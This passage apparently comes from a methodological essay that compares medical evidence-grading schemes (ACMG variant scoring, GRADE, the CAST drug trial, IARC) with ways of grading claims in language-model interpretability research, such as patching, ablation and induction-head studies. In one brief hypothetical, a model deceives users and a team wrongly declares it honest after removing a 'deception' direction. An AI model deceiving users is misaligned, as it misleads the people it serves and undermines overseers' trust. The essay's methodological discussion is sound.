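Sixteen of the 18 combinations fitted the model. In one exception, the guidelines call a variant with two strong items of evidence pathogenic, but the model gives it a probability of only 97.5%. In the other, they call a variant with one very strong and one moderate item only likely pathogenic, although its probability is 99.4%.

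Tavtigian and colleagues searched for factors that would reproduce the guideline committee's categories, which the committee had created without considering Bayes' rule. The value 350 is one of several that work. The factors are therefore a consistent version of expert judgment rather than measurements. Geneticists can now calculate some weights from data. *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator*, for example, does this for studies that compare how often a variant appears in people with and without a disease.

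Multiplying the factors is correct only if the items are independent, meaning that one result does not make another more or less likely once we know whether the variant is pathogenic. Garrett and colleagues therefore list pairs of items that laboratories may not count together. For example, a variant may stop a gene from producing a working protein, which is evidence in itself, but prediction software often already takes this into account, so a laboratory that counted both would use the same fact twice. In July 2026 ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) announced an extra cap on three related scores in the calculator for the draft fourth version of the system.

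Garrett and colleagues add two more safeguards to the genetics system, so the grade doesn't depend only on the total points. A single very strong item has enough points for "likely pathogenic", but laboratories must have at least two items in case one is wrong. They must also leave a variant as uncertain if the evidence against pathogenicity is worth more than one item of "supporting" strength. A variant with 12 points for and 2 against has a net score of 10, which is normally enough for "pathogenic", but it remains uncertain because the contradictory evidence may mean that one of the items is wrong.

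### Two findings about a feature

The same arithmetic shows why it matters how two interpretability methods can fail. Suppose researchers claim that a certain feature makes a model add a safety warning to its answers. All the numbers here are invented. One in ten such claims is true, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The researchers patch the feature into a run without a warning, and a warning appears. This happens for 78% of true claims and 18% of false ones, so the result multiplies the odds by 78 ÷ 18 = 4.33 and raises the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 32%.

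Next they study the weights and find that the feature feeds directly into the words of the warning. If this result is just as informative, and would be wrong for different reasons, it multiplies the odds by 4.33 again:

(1 ÷ 9) × 4.33 × 4.33 = 2.08, a probability of about 68%.

Now suppose that they patch again instead, with different replacement values. If the claim is false, the first patch probably worked through a path the model does not normally use, and the second patch is likely to work the same way. Among claims that passed the first test, 96% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones pass the second. The factor is only 96 ÷ 80 = 1.2:

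(1 ÷ 9) × 4.33 × 1.2 = 0.58, a probability of about 37%.

A grader who treated the two patches as independent would report 68% when the evidence supports 37%. Matching one independent finding would take about eight more results, each with a factor of 1.2. In practice eight would not be enough, because most false claims that survive several patches have the hidden path and will survive the next patch too.

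This is why two versions of patching count as replication, while patching plus an analysis of the weights can count as triangulation. Replication is still worth doing, mainly because a failure would be evidence against the claim. In the example, 4% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones fail the second patch, so a failure would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.2 and cut its probability from 32% to 9%.

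The name of a method is only a rough guide to how it fails. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of disabling the same song region in a zebra finch's brain. Briefly silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but it also disturbs the circuits downstream. Destroying it permanently causes problems that later disappear, because the brain has time to recover. Similarly, ablation can miss a component that has a backup, and patching can exaggerate the importance of one that the model doesn't use. Agreement between an ablation and a patch may therefore be better evidence than agreement between two patches, even though ablation and patching are both interventions.

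### Do two methods find the same circuit?

The measure of overlap that Mechanistic Validity asks graders to report is known as the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one method finds a circuit of five heads and another finds a circuit of six, with three heads in both. Together the circuits contain eight different heads, so J = 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no heads in common score 0.

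The index is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap chance would produce. Two random sets of k parts, drawn from the same N, have an index of about k ÷ (2N − k). That is about 0.10 for sets of 26 heads from the 144 in GPT-2 Small, and 0.003 for sets of 200 connections from the model's 32,491. An index of 0.10 is therefore no better than chance for these sets of heads, but far above chance for these sets of connections.

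In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much a circuit depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale ran thousands of combinations of published settings on GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task, varying the search method, kind of ablation and scoring method. Across the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, the median overlap between circuits was 4%. The most common description, from 41% of the combinations, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, placed it in late layers.

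The 4% exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one still has an index of only 0.001, and by Mahale's counts 18% of all pairs combine those two sizes. But among circuits of the same size, the part of the model credited (early, middle or late layers) still differed in 27% of pairs. The circuits also matched barely more than chance in which prompts they got right, with a kappa of 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size.

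Two circuits can share few connections and still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a repeated sequence. They kept the search method fixed and varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect a difference, as they did in small models that had learned two separate rules.

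High overlap can mislead too. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an automatically found circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made indirect-object circuit but had a faithfulness score of 0%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a search method could also score perfectly by returning the same circuit for every task.

Measuring how many components two circuits share should be paired with a functional test, such as whether both circuits succeed on the same prompts or whether one works on the other's data. Mechanistic Validity treats disagreement between methods as a result in its own right. In its project, an analysis of weights and a form of patching picked circuits that shared almost no components. One of the methods may be faulty, the two may detect different real properties, or the claim may be too vague to specify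 what belongs in the circuit. Hu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the algorithm stays the same while the components that carry it out change, in which case comparing lists of components is the wrong test.

### The case for induction heads

Induction heads have the most varied support of any mechanism found in language models. When a word appears a second time, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it the first time. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley", for example, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after a later "Mrs". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads also account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token (a word or part of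 a word) than the 50th.

They studied 34 models and presented six arguments, along with many of the reasons for doubt:

| Evidence | Finding | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning jumps | Other mechanisms may form at the same time; the large models had only about 15 snapshots |
| Changed design | Letting each head use the previous token gave one-layer models in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier | This shows the simplest way to get the ability, and large models may use others as well |
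| Ablation | In small models without MLPs, removing the heads removed almost all in-context learning | MLPs and similar heads can hide a head's importance; nobody ablated the largest models |
| Examples | Some induction heads in a large model also help to translate or to match abstract patterns | The examples are few and hand-picked |
| Weights | In small models, the weights show how the heads find and copy the earlier text | The analysis does not work for models with MLPs, and does not show how much of the ability comes from these heads |
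| Continuity | Small and large models look alike on the measurements | Large models have room for mechanisms that small ones lack |

These six arguments are not independent, because the first two rest on the same jump in training and the last extends the others to larger models. If a grader gave each argument the weakest genetic factor, 2.08, the product would be 81, which would raise a prior of 10% to 90%. If only three were independent and the rest added nothing, the prior would rise only to 50%.

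Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence for two claims separately, first that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and second that they contribute most of it. They did this for three classes of model. For small models without MLPs, they rated the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For large models, they rated the evidence for the second claim as medium and correlational.

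Later ablations support the weaker claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the induction heads from two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reduced their performance on an artificial prediction task to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of random heads did little harm. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a weaker result from removing only the best induction head in each of eight small models. The effect was clear in three but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family, perhaps because other heads took over. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least comparable damage. These studies replicate the original ablations on new models, but self-repair can distort the results of all of them.

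In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simplified model and task, training can only move the weights within 19 dimensions. They also found that just three of these dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. Self-repair cannot undermine a proof, but the simplified model may differ from a real one in ways that matter.

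The claim about most in-context learning has held up less well, partly because the term has two meanings. It can mean better prediction late in a text, or few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. Some heads score highly as both types, so when the researchers ablated one type, they left the top heads of the other intact. They concluded that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more, while removing induction heads hurt the token score that Olsson and colleagues had used more.

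So the high tier that Mechanistic Validity gives induction heads fits the claim that they continue repeated patterns, but not the claim that they explain most in-context learning in large models, however long the list of evidence is.

### Choosing a rule

| Rule | Strength | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, with every condition required | Plenty of one kind of evidence cannot hide a serious gap | A single missing or unlucky test can hold back a well-supported claim |
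| Start at a level and adjust | Graders can judge how much a flaw matters in context | The steps are coarse, and careful graders may weigh the same flaw differently |
| Weighted items | Every finding counts, including contrary ones, and the size of its effect is visible | The result depends on the prior, the weights and independence |

The third rule is the most informative, but nobody has measured the odds factors it needs for patching, ablation, probing or any other interpretability method. Researchers would have to apply each method to many true and false claims about networks with known mechanisms, then count how often it gave a positive result for each kind. The 86 partly artificial models that Lan and colleagues recommend could be a start, though factors measured on built-in circuits might not hold for natural ones.

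The prior is just as uncertain. In the feature example, two independent findings raised the probability from 10% to 68%. If only one candidate in 100 were right, which is quite possible when a researcher picks from thousands of features, the same findings would raise it from 1% to 16%.

For now, the odds are more useful for checking a grader's reasoning than for producing a grade. A grader can group the findings by what would make them wrong and count each group roughly once, however many experiments it contains. If a flaw affects every group, as unreliable measurement does, the grade should be capped. Other gaps should lower the grade only for the claims they affect. The grader can also publish the component ratings alongside the overall grade. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (Bouzinier and Etin, 2026) does this for genetic findings. It gives an overall credibility rating and separate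 ratings for matters such as sample size and replication, because clinicians and researchers may weigh them differently.

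## Does medicine's ranking suit claims about mechanisms?

CEBM's 2011 table ranks mechanism-based reasoning last, one level below case series. Most interpretability claims are about mechanisms, so if the field copied medicine's ranking, it might seem to discredit its own subject.

Much of the conflict comes from two uses of the word "mechanism". In medicine, mechanism-based reasoning starts from a mechanism and ends with a prediction about patients. A doctor may know that a drug relaxes blood vessels and that relaxed vessels lower blood pressure, and conclude that the drug will prevent strokes. CEBM gave a low rank to conclusions like the one about strokes, not to the laboratory work on blood vessels. Its table covers questions such as whether a test is accurate or a treatment helps, but not how a treatment works. In interpretability, the mechanism is usually the conclusion, which researchers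 reach through experiments such as ablation and patching.

But interpretability researchers sometimes reason like the doctor. Suppose a team finds a direction that is active when a model deceives users, removes it, and concludes that the model is now honest. The team has inferred an outcome from a mechanism, and medicine gives us good reasons to distrust that inference.

### The antiarrhythmic drugs

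A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, causing some beats to come too early. These extra beats can turn into a chaotic rhythm that soon kills the patient. Large studies had linked irregular rhythms to 25% to 50% of sudden cardiac deaths. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would save lives. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, takes this account from the philosopher Jeremy Howick, who uses it as a warning against mechanistic evidence.

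The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the belief. Its investigators enrolled heart attack survivors whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and assigned them at random to a drug or a placebo. They stopped the use of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The 1991 report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the deaths after an average of ten months:

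| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The risk of death was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and further heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so doctors who watched only for those would have had no warning of the higher death rate.

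The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as their makers had promised, since the trial admitted only patients in whom they did so. But fewer extra beats did not lead to fewer deaths. People had expected them to because irregular rhythms were associated with sudden death, and they had assumed the rhythms were a cause they could safely remove. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

In GRADE's terms, the extra beats were a surrogate outcome, and so is the activity of a "deception" direction. Removing the direction changes the surrogate, but the team still has to measure how often the model deceives people.

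Howick concludes from CAST that statistical evidence from trials is a better guide than mechanistic evidence when the body's workings are complex and poorly understood. Another philosopher, Bennett Holman, blames the drug industry instead. In Holman's account, which Leefmann summarises, experts disagreed about the theory from the start. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. A cardiologist with company funding then led an expert panel that backed using suppression of extra beats, rather than survival, as the outcome for drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted this, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit.

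Holman is right that CAST does not show what good mechanistic evidence is worth, because the mechanistic evidence in that case was weak and contested. But a narrower version of Howick's conclusion still holds. Better laboratory work on extra beats would not have shown how many patients would die, because that could only be learned by counting deaths.

### Correlation and mechanism together

In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) object to ranking evidence about mechanisms at the bottom, though they accept that stories about mechanisms have misled doctors, as they did for centuries about bloodletting. They argue that establishing that A causes B in medicine normally requires showing both that A and B are correlated and that some mechanism links them. They use "correlation" broadly, so the result of a randomised trial counts as evidence of correlation.

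Evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanisms each make up for a weakness in the other. Correlations can arise without causation. One randomised trial found a link between the length of patients' hospital stays and prayers that strangers said for them after the patients had recovered or died. Hardly anyone believes the prayers worked, because no known mechanism could connect them to the earlier stay. Evidence of a mechanism can also mislead, because other mechanisms may mask its effect. Exercise burns calories but also increases appetite, and only a study of people who exercise can show which effect is larger.

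The first trials of streptomycin against tuberculosis, which began in 1947, show how trials and evidence about mechanisms work together. Investigators gave 55 patients the drug and bed rest, and 52 patients bed rest alone. After six months the patients on streptomycin had improved dramatically. But the investigators also tested the patients' bacteria, and by the end of the second month the bacteria had become resistant to the drug in 63% of the cases examined. In the long run, streptomycin alone proved no better than bed rest. The investigators therefore ran a second trial that added another drug, PAS, to suppress the resistant bacteria. Among patients who still had detectable bacteria after six months, the bacteria were fully sensitive to streptomycin in 89% of those on both drugs and 21% of those on streptomycin alone.

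The trial result alone would have led to the wrong policy, and the laboratory tests alone could not have shown that patients improved. For interpretability, this suggests dividing evidence differently from the usual split between observation and intervention. An ablation resembles a drug trial because it shows that a component makes a difference without showing the steps in between. An analysis of the weights resembles the tests on the bacteria. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated part, is a case of masking. A claim that a component produces a behaviour by doing a particular computation needs both kinds of evidence. The group-operations dispute arose because researchers who agreed on the network's behaviour disagreed about the steps that produced it.

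Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their thesis is controversial. They also allow that a single excellent trial could in principle establish both things, since ruling out every other explanation would show that some mechanism must exist. This concession makes the thesis hard to refute, but also less demanding than it first appears, because knowing that a mechanism exists falls far short of knowing what it is, which is what interpretability researchers want to know.

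### Grading evidence of mechanisms

If evidence of mechanisms should be considered alongside trials, graders need a way to judge its quality. Clarke and colleagues offered some preliminary criteria. Evidence for a mechanism is better when independent methods and independent research groups confirm its parts, when researchers have found most of the parts, when similar mechanisms are known elsewhere, and when the mechanism operates in a wide range of conditions. They did not rank these criteria, because the importance of each depends on the case.

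A fuller scheme followed in 2018 from Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*. They separate the quality of the evidence from the confidence it justifies. Quality runs from high to very low and depends on how likely further research is to change that confidence. Quality and confidence together give a claim one of seven statuses:

| Evidence | If it favours the claim | If it counts against the claim |
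|---|---|---|
| High quality, justifying high confidence | Established | Ruled out |
| Moderate quality, justifying high confidence | Provisionally established | Provisionally ruled out |
| At least moderate quality, clearly favouring one side; or low quality, justifying high confidence | Arguably true | Arguably false |
| Anything else | Speculative | Speculative |

An example from the book shows how the quality of evidence differs from confidence in a claim. Suppose the evidence so far justifies 75% confidence in a claim, and a reviewer learns that another study will move this figure by 25 points, but not in which direction. Confidence could fall to 50% or rise to 100%. Parkkinen and colleagues would not call the claim established, or even provisionally established, until somebody had read the study.

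Reviewers judging whether a treatment works give one status to the correlation and another to the mechanism, and the causal claim receives the lower of the two. Before CAST, the claim that antiarrhythmic drugs saved lives would have received a low status under this rule, however good the theory looked, because nobody had shown that patients on the drugs lived longer. Like the cap in Mechanistic Validity, the rule can be too strict. If a treatment has excellent trial results but a poorly understood mechanism, the claim that it works keeps a high status only if reviewers accept the trials as evidence that some mechanism exists.

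The seven statuses suit interpretability better than the Oxford levels do. They apply directly to claims about mechanisms, and they distinguish a claim that nobody has tested properly from one that the evidence counts against. A grader might rate the claim that one direction can switch refusal on and off as "provisionally established", and the claim that refusal depends on that direction alone as "arguably false". Mechanistic Validity has only one label, "disconfirmed", for all claims that the evidence counts against.

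At least one official body already lets evidence about mechanisms change its classifications. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances and other exposures into groups by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Its reviewers combine evidence on cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanisms. According to IARC, strong mechanistic evidence has played a growing part in its evaluations since 1991, and IARC's *2019 Preamble summary statement* (2019) describes a revision of the rules that gave mechanistic evidence more emphasis.

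Two recent decisions show how the third stream, mechanistic evidence, can affect a classification. For talc, IARC (2024) lists limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence from human cells and experimental systems. IARC put talc in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic". A year earlier, reviewers had given the same ratings to the human and animal evidence on PFOA, a chemical once used to make non-stick coatings. But the strong mechanistic evidence on PFOA included studies of exposed people, so they put it in Group 1, "carcinogenic".

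Mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification. In 1999 IARC moved saccharin out of the "possibly carcinogenic" group because the sweetener caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that does not occur in people.

All three cases depended on whether the mechanism operated in the population the claim was about. An interpretability grader could apply the same test by giving more weight to experiments on the model in question than to experiments on a smaller stand-in.

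### What a higher rank could mean

Some philosophers reject rankings by method altogether. Jacob Stegenga, the best known of them, objects partly because hierarchies compare ideal types of study, while reviewers must assess real ones. A reviewer cannot tell from a ranking whether to trust a randomised trial with certain biases or an observational study with different ones.

In *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, Jerkert (2021) largely agrees that rankings do not help reviewers combine evidence, but adds that people often argue about rankings without saying what "stronger" means. He distinguishes four meanings, and the table applies each to the claim that interventions on a network are stronger evidence than probes.

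| What "stronger" means | Is it true of interventions and probes? |
|---|---|
| Any study of the higher kind beats any study of the lower kind | No, because a patch can work through a path the model never uses |
| The higher kind wins if all else is equal | Hard to say, because a patch and a probe differ in too many ways |
| The higher kind typically gives stronger evidence | Plausible for claims about causes, but nobody has measured it |
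| The best study of the higher kind beats the best study of the lower kind | Very likely for claims about causes, but of little use in judging an ordinary study |

Many critics of evidence-based medicine attack the first meaning, and early handbooks gave them some reason to. One advised doctors to stop reading a paper once they saw the study was not randomised. Jerkert thinks this may be sensible for a doctor with two minutes to choose a treatment, but not for a panel with a year. The third meaning fits GRADE best, because raters initially rank trials above observational studies but can then reverse the order.

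Christopher Blunt, in a 2015 doctoral thesis on evidence hierarchies, objected to the weaker meanings as well. He argued that a ranking that makes only modest claims gives doctors too little guidance. People who defend it as a rule of thumb need data showing that following it leads to better decisions, and he found such data lacking. He also criticised GRADE for leaving out information about why patients respond differently to the same treatment, which is often what a doctor most needs to know.

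Defenders reply that a default is still useful when reviewers have nothing better. Howick and Mebius argue that if a well-conducted trial and a well-conducted observational study conflict, it is reasonable to side with the trial. A ranking can also show which kind of research is missing. Both points apply to interpretability. If a probe suggests that a model uses a concept and a careful ablation suggests that it doesn't, reviewers should usually side with the ablation. A claim that rests only on probes should next be tested with an intervention.

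Blunt's demand for data is fair, though, and interpretability researchers are in a better position to meet it than doctors are, because they can test their methods on networks built with known mechanisms.

### Patients and networks

Among medical studies, circuit research most resembles the n-of-1 trial, which is run on a single patient. Some rankings put such a trial at the top for deciding what will help that patient, but it is poor evidence about anyone else. Similarly, a researcher who runs thousands of interventions on GPT-2 Small may learn a great deal about that model but very little about others.

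Experimental conditions are far better within a single model than in medicine. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the field "the strange science" because its experiments are perfectly reproducible and its observations exact. Anyone with the weights can read every activation and change any of them at any point. An ablation on a small model can also run on thousands of prompts in an afternoon, while a drug trial needs years and hundreds of volunteers.

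Medicine ranks randomised trials first mainly because they reduce confounding between treated and untreated patients. This reason does not apply when an interpretability researcher can run each prompt with and without an ablation, because each prompt then serves as its own control. There are also no patients who might drop out or guess which treatment they received.

Confounding can still enter through the prompts. If all the harmful requests in a test set are longer than the harmless ones, a direction that seems to track harm may track length instead. Researchers have to balance or randomise the prompts to prevent this. An intervention can also push a network into a state that no real input would produce, a problem that is less familiar in medicine.

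Medicine has three other advantages, one of which is its outcome measures. Death means the same thing in every trial, and for many diseases researchers agree on which outcomes to count. Interpretability researchers choose among logit difference, loss, accuracy and the probability of an answer, and the choice can change the conclusion, as it did in the dispute over the patch in GPT-2 Small's MLP.

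Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard than matching the model's outputs. Their standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the model's activations, layer by layer. This would rule out an explanation that reaches the right outputs through different steps. But researchers still have to decide how to translate a step such as "find the repeated name" into activations, and how close the match must be. As the work on flexible alignment maps showed, a translation that is too flexible can make almost any explanation fit.

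Medicine also has better-defined populations than interpretability does. "Adults with heart failure" is an existing group that investigators can sample, but nobody has a list of the models that a claim about "language models" covers, and companies add new ones every month. The population of inputs is just as poorly defined. Researchers often write prompts from a few templates, without sampling from any defined population, and then describe the result as a fact about how the model handles grammar or names.

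Finally, GRADE raters usually have several studies to combine, but most interpretability claims come from a single paper on one or a few models. Even when several groups study the same task, they tend to use different prompts, ablations and scores, so no one can meaningfully average their results.

### Which parts of GRADE carry over

GRADE's starting levels do not carry over to interpretability, because they depend on whether investigators assigned treatments at random. Graders would also have to drop most of the risk-of-bias checklist, except for blinding, which still matters when a person or a language model judges what a feature means. They would need to add items such as comparisons with an untrained network and with random components, and a check that altered activations stay within their normal range.

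The rule that a large effect can raise a rating is also unsafe for claims about networks. Setting an important layer to zero can ruin nearly every behaviour at once, so a large effect may show only that the model broke. The effect should count in favour of a claim only if it is much larger than the effect on other tasks and the effect of removing other parts of the same size.

Imprecision still matters for claims about mechanisms, but in a different form. More prompts can make the interval around a score as narrow as the researcher likes, but they don't measure variation between models. If a team trains five networks and finds the same circuit in all five, the 95% interval for the share of such networks that contain the circuit still runs from 48% to 100%. A grader can ignore this interval when a claim is about one model, but it matters more than the number of prompts when the claim is about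 a type of model.

Indirectness is probably the most useful part of GRADE for interpretability, and it applies almost unchanged. The four parts of a PICO question have close equivalents: the model and its inputs, the intervention, the control condition and the score. A mismatch between the study and the claim in any of these weakens the evidence. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors extended CAST's result from people who had had heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct data. Evidence from GPT-2 Small is at least as indirect for a claim about a current chat model.

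Knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem. Clarke and colleagues describe a nutrition programme that succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu by teaching mothers how to feed their children. A similar programme in Bangladesh largely failed because the children's paternal grandmothers bought and prepared the food. The planners could have discovered this by checking the step most likely to differ between the two places. Interpretability researchers can likewise test the most doubtful step of a circuit in the new model without tracing the whole circuit again.

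Medicine's practice of lowering a rating for inconsistent results also suits claims about mechanisms. But when circuits differ between models, the models may really work differently, as they seemed to in the task of recalling capital cities. The grader should then rate the claim for each model separately and lower the rating only for the general claim. Disagreement between two measurements of the same circuit in the same model is a better reason to doubt the evidence itself.

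Publication bias may be worse in interpretability than in medicine, because interventions take so little time to run. A drug company can hide a few failed trials, but a researcher can test hundreds of features in a morning and publish only the one that worked. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high, and no regulator keeps records of the failed tests, whereas one did for the antidepressant trials.

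However, if the model and code are public, a grader can repeat the whole search, see how many candidates failed, and test the successful one on new prompts. A medical reviewer who suspects missing trials can only look for gaps in a chart of the published ones.

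## Do graders agree, and do higher grades hold up better?

A grade is useful only if other competent graders would give a similar one, and if claims with higher grades turn out to be right more often. Medical researchers have tested GRADE on both points, with mixed results. For interpretability, there are a few figures on agreement but apparently none on whether claims with higher grades hold up better.

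### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose they each sort the same 100 claims into "supported" and "not supported":

| | B: supported | B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A: not supported | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 claims. But A calls 60% of the claims supported and B calls 50% supported, so even if their grades were unrelated they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

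κ = (observed − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance.

Alpha is also about 0.40 for this table. It works for any number of graders, and it can treat a two-tier disagreement as worse than a one-tier disagreement. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", those up to 0.60 "moderate" and those up to 0.80 "substantial".

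Both statistics depend on how common each grade is. If A and B each call 93 of the 100 claims supported and agree on 90, chance alone would produce 87% agreement, and kappa is only 0.23. Kappa can therefore be low even when graders disagree on few claims, so it is best read alongside the raw percentage.

### How often GRADE raters agree

In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) applied GRADE to three of their own systematic reviews. Two people from a group of four graded each review independently. All four had at least four years' experience with systematic reviews. In the table, decimals are kappas and percentages are raw agreement.

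| Criterion | Bronchiolitis (51 assessments) | Shoulder tendon tears (24) | Pain after hip fracture (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Hartling and colleagues reported percent agreement instead of kappa when at least one rater had given every item the same rating. Kappa is uninformative then, because a rater who always answers "direct" agrees with a colleague exactly as often as chance predicts.

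Raters usually agreed most on consistency, where they could rely on a number, I², which is the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. As a rough guide, they called results inconsistent above 50% and consistent below 20%. To judge precision, they needed to know the smallest effect that would change a clinical decision, which has no agreed value in some areas of medicine. Under Core GRADE, raters now choose a threshold explicitly, which may help. Some disagreement was only about what the grades meant. Some raters thought a single study was enough for "low" and kept "very low" for outcomes with no evidence at all.

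Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, tried to make grading more mechanical by splitting GRADE's five reasons for downgrading evidence into about 30 questions. Seven reviewers, six of them with no formal training in GRADE, answered the questions for 29 meta-analyses, with two reviewers for each. Agreement was substantial or better for about 70% of the questions. It was perfect on the size of I² and the number of studies, which reviewers can mostly copy from the paper, but only 0.25 on whether the trials had reported their outcomes selectively.

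Agreement was worse than chance on two questions, whether the patients studied were close enough to those in the review question and whether the treatments were. Both questions concern indirectness, the part of GRADE that seems to transfer best to interpretability. Meader and colleagues suspect that the reviewers, who could not confer, were unsure what the target population and treatment were. Graders would have the same difficulty with a claim about "language models" that rests on experiments with GPT-2 Small, unless researchers specified which models the claim covered.

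The checklist also leaves the hardest step to the rater. Two reviewers can give identical answers to every question and still disagree on whether a problem should lower the grade by one level, two levels or not at all. So these figures show that people can extract the same information from a review, but not that they would reach the same grade.

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) reached a more favourable verdict in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. Their raters, members of the GRADE Working Group or students of research methods, completed two training exercises and then graded 16 outcomes on their own. Meader and colleagues describe agreement between individual raters as moderate in both groups, and conclude from this study and Hartling's that one assessor may not be enough.

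Later figures are similar. Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, reviewed studies of GRADE's reliability and reported that agreement on the overall grade ranged from fair to substantial, depending partly on the raters' experience. They also trained a model on 13,440 graded bodies of evidence from Cochrane reviews. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.74 for separating the upper two grades from the lower two, but 0.5 for choosing among all four. No model could reproduce the human grades perfectly if those grades themselves vary.

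### Do high grades last?

Agreement between graders is of little use if the grades don't predict which findings will hold up. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested this most directly in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded high, each with more than eight randomised trials. For each question, they pooled only the earliest trials, perhaps the first four or six, and wrote up what a reviewer would have known at that point, producing 160 documents in total.

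Thirteen professional reviewers graded the documents, two per document, without knowing the results of the later trials. Their agreement was 0.56 on a measure similar to kappa. Gartlehner and colleagues then compared each early estimate with the final one. They counted an estimate as stable if its statistical significance had not changed and its size was still similar, under three definitions of "similar".

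In an earlier survey, 208 producers and users of systematic reviews expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to remain stable, and at most 33% of very low-grade ones. Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% to 76% of high-grade estimates remained stable, depending on the definition of stability. Even under the strictest definition, 54% of very low-grade estimates remained stable. Only moderate-grade estimates remained stable as often as expected.

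They also calculated a C index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen estimate that stayed stable had a better grade than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

This is a poor result, but the study makes it hard to say how poor. Only 17 documents received a high grade, so the 71% is 12 out of 17. Its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 90%, which includes the 86% that people expected. All 50 questions ended with strong evidence, so the weak early evidence in this sample was probably better than weak evidence usually is. The final estimate also included the early trials, which makes every early estimate look more stable than it would if compared with new trials alone.

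The result also depends on how the test defines success. If later trials halved an estimated benefit without eliminating it, this test could count the estimate as unstable, even though a rater who had graded only the claim that some benefit exists would have been right. Even with these allowances, a "high" grade does not guarantee a particular number. The grades ordered the evidence slightly better than chance, which was much worse than experienced users expected.

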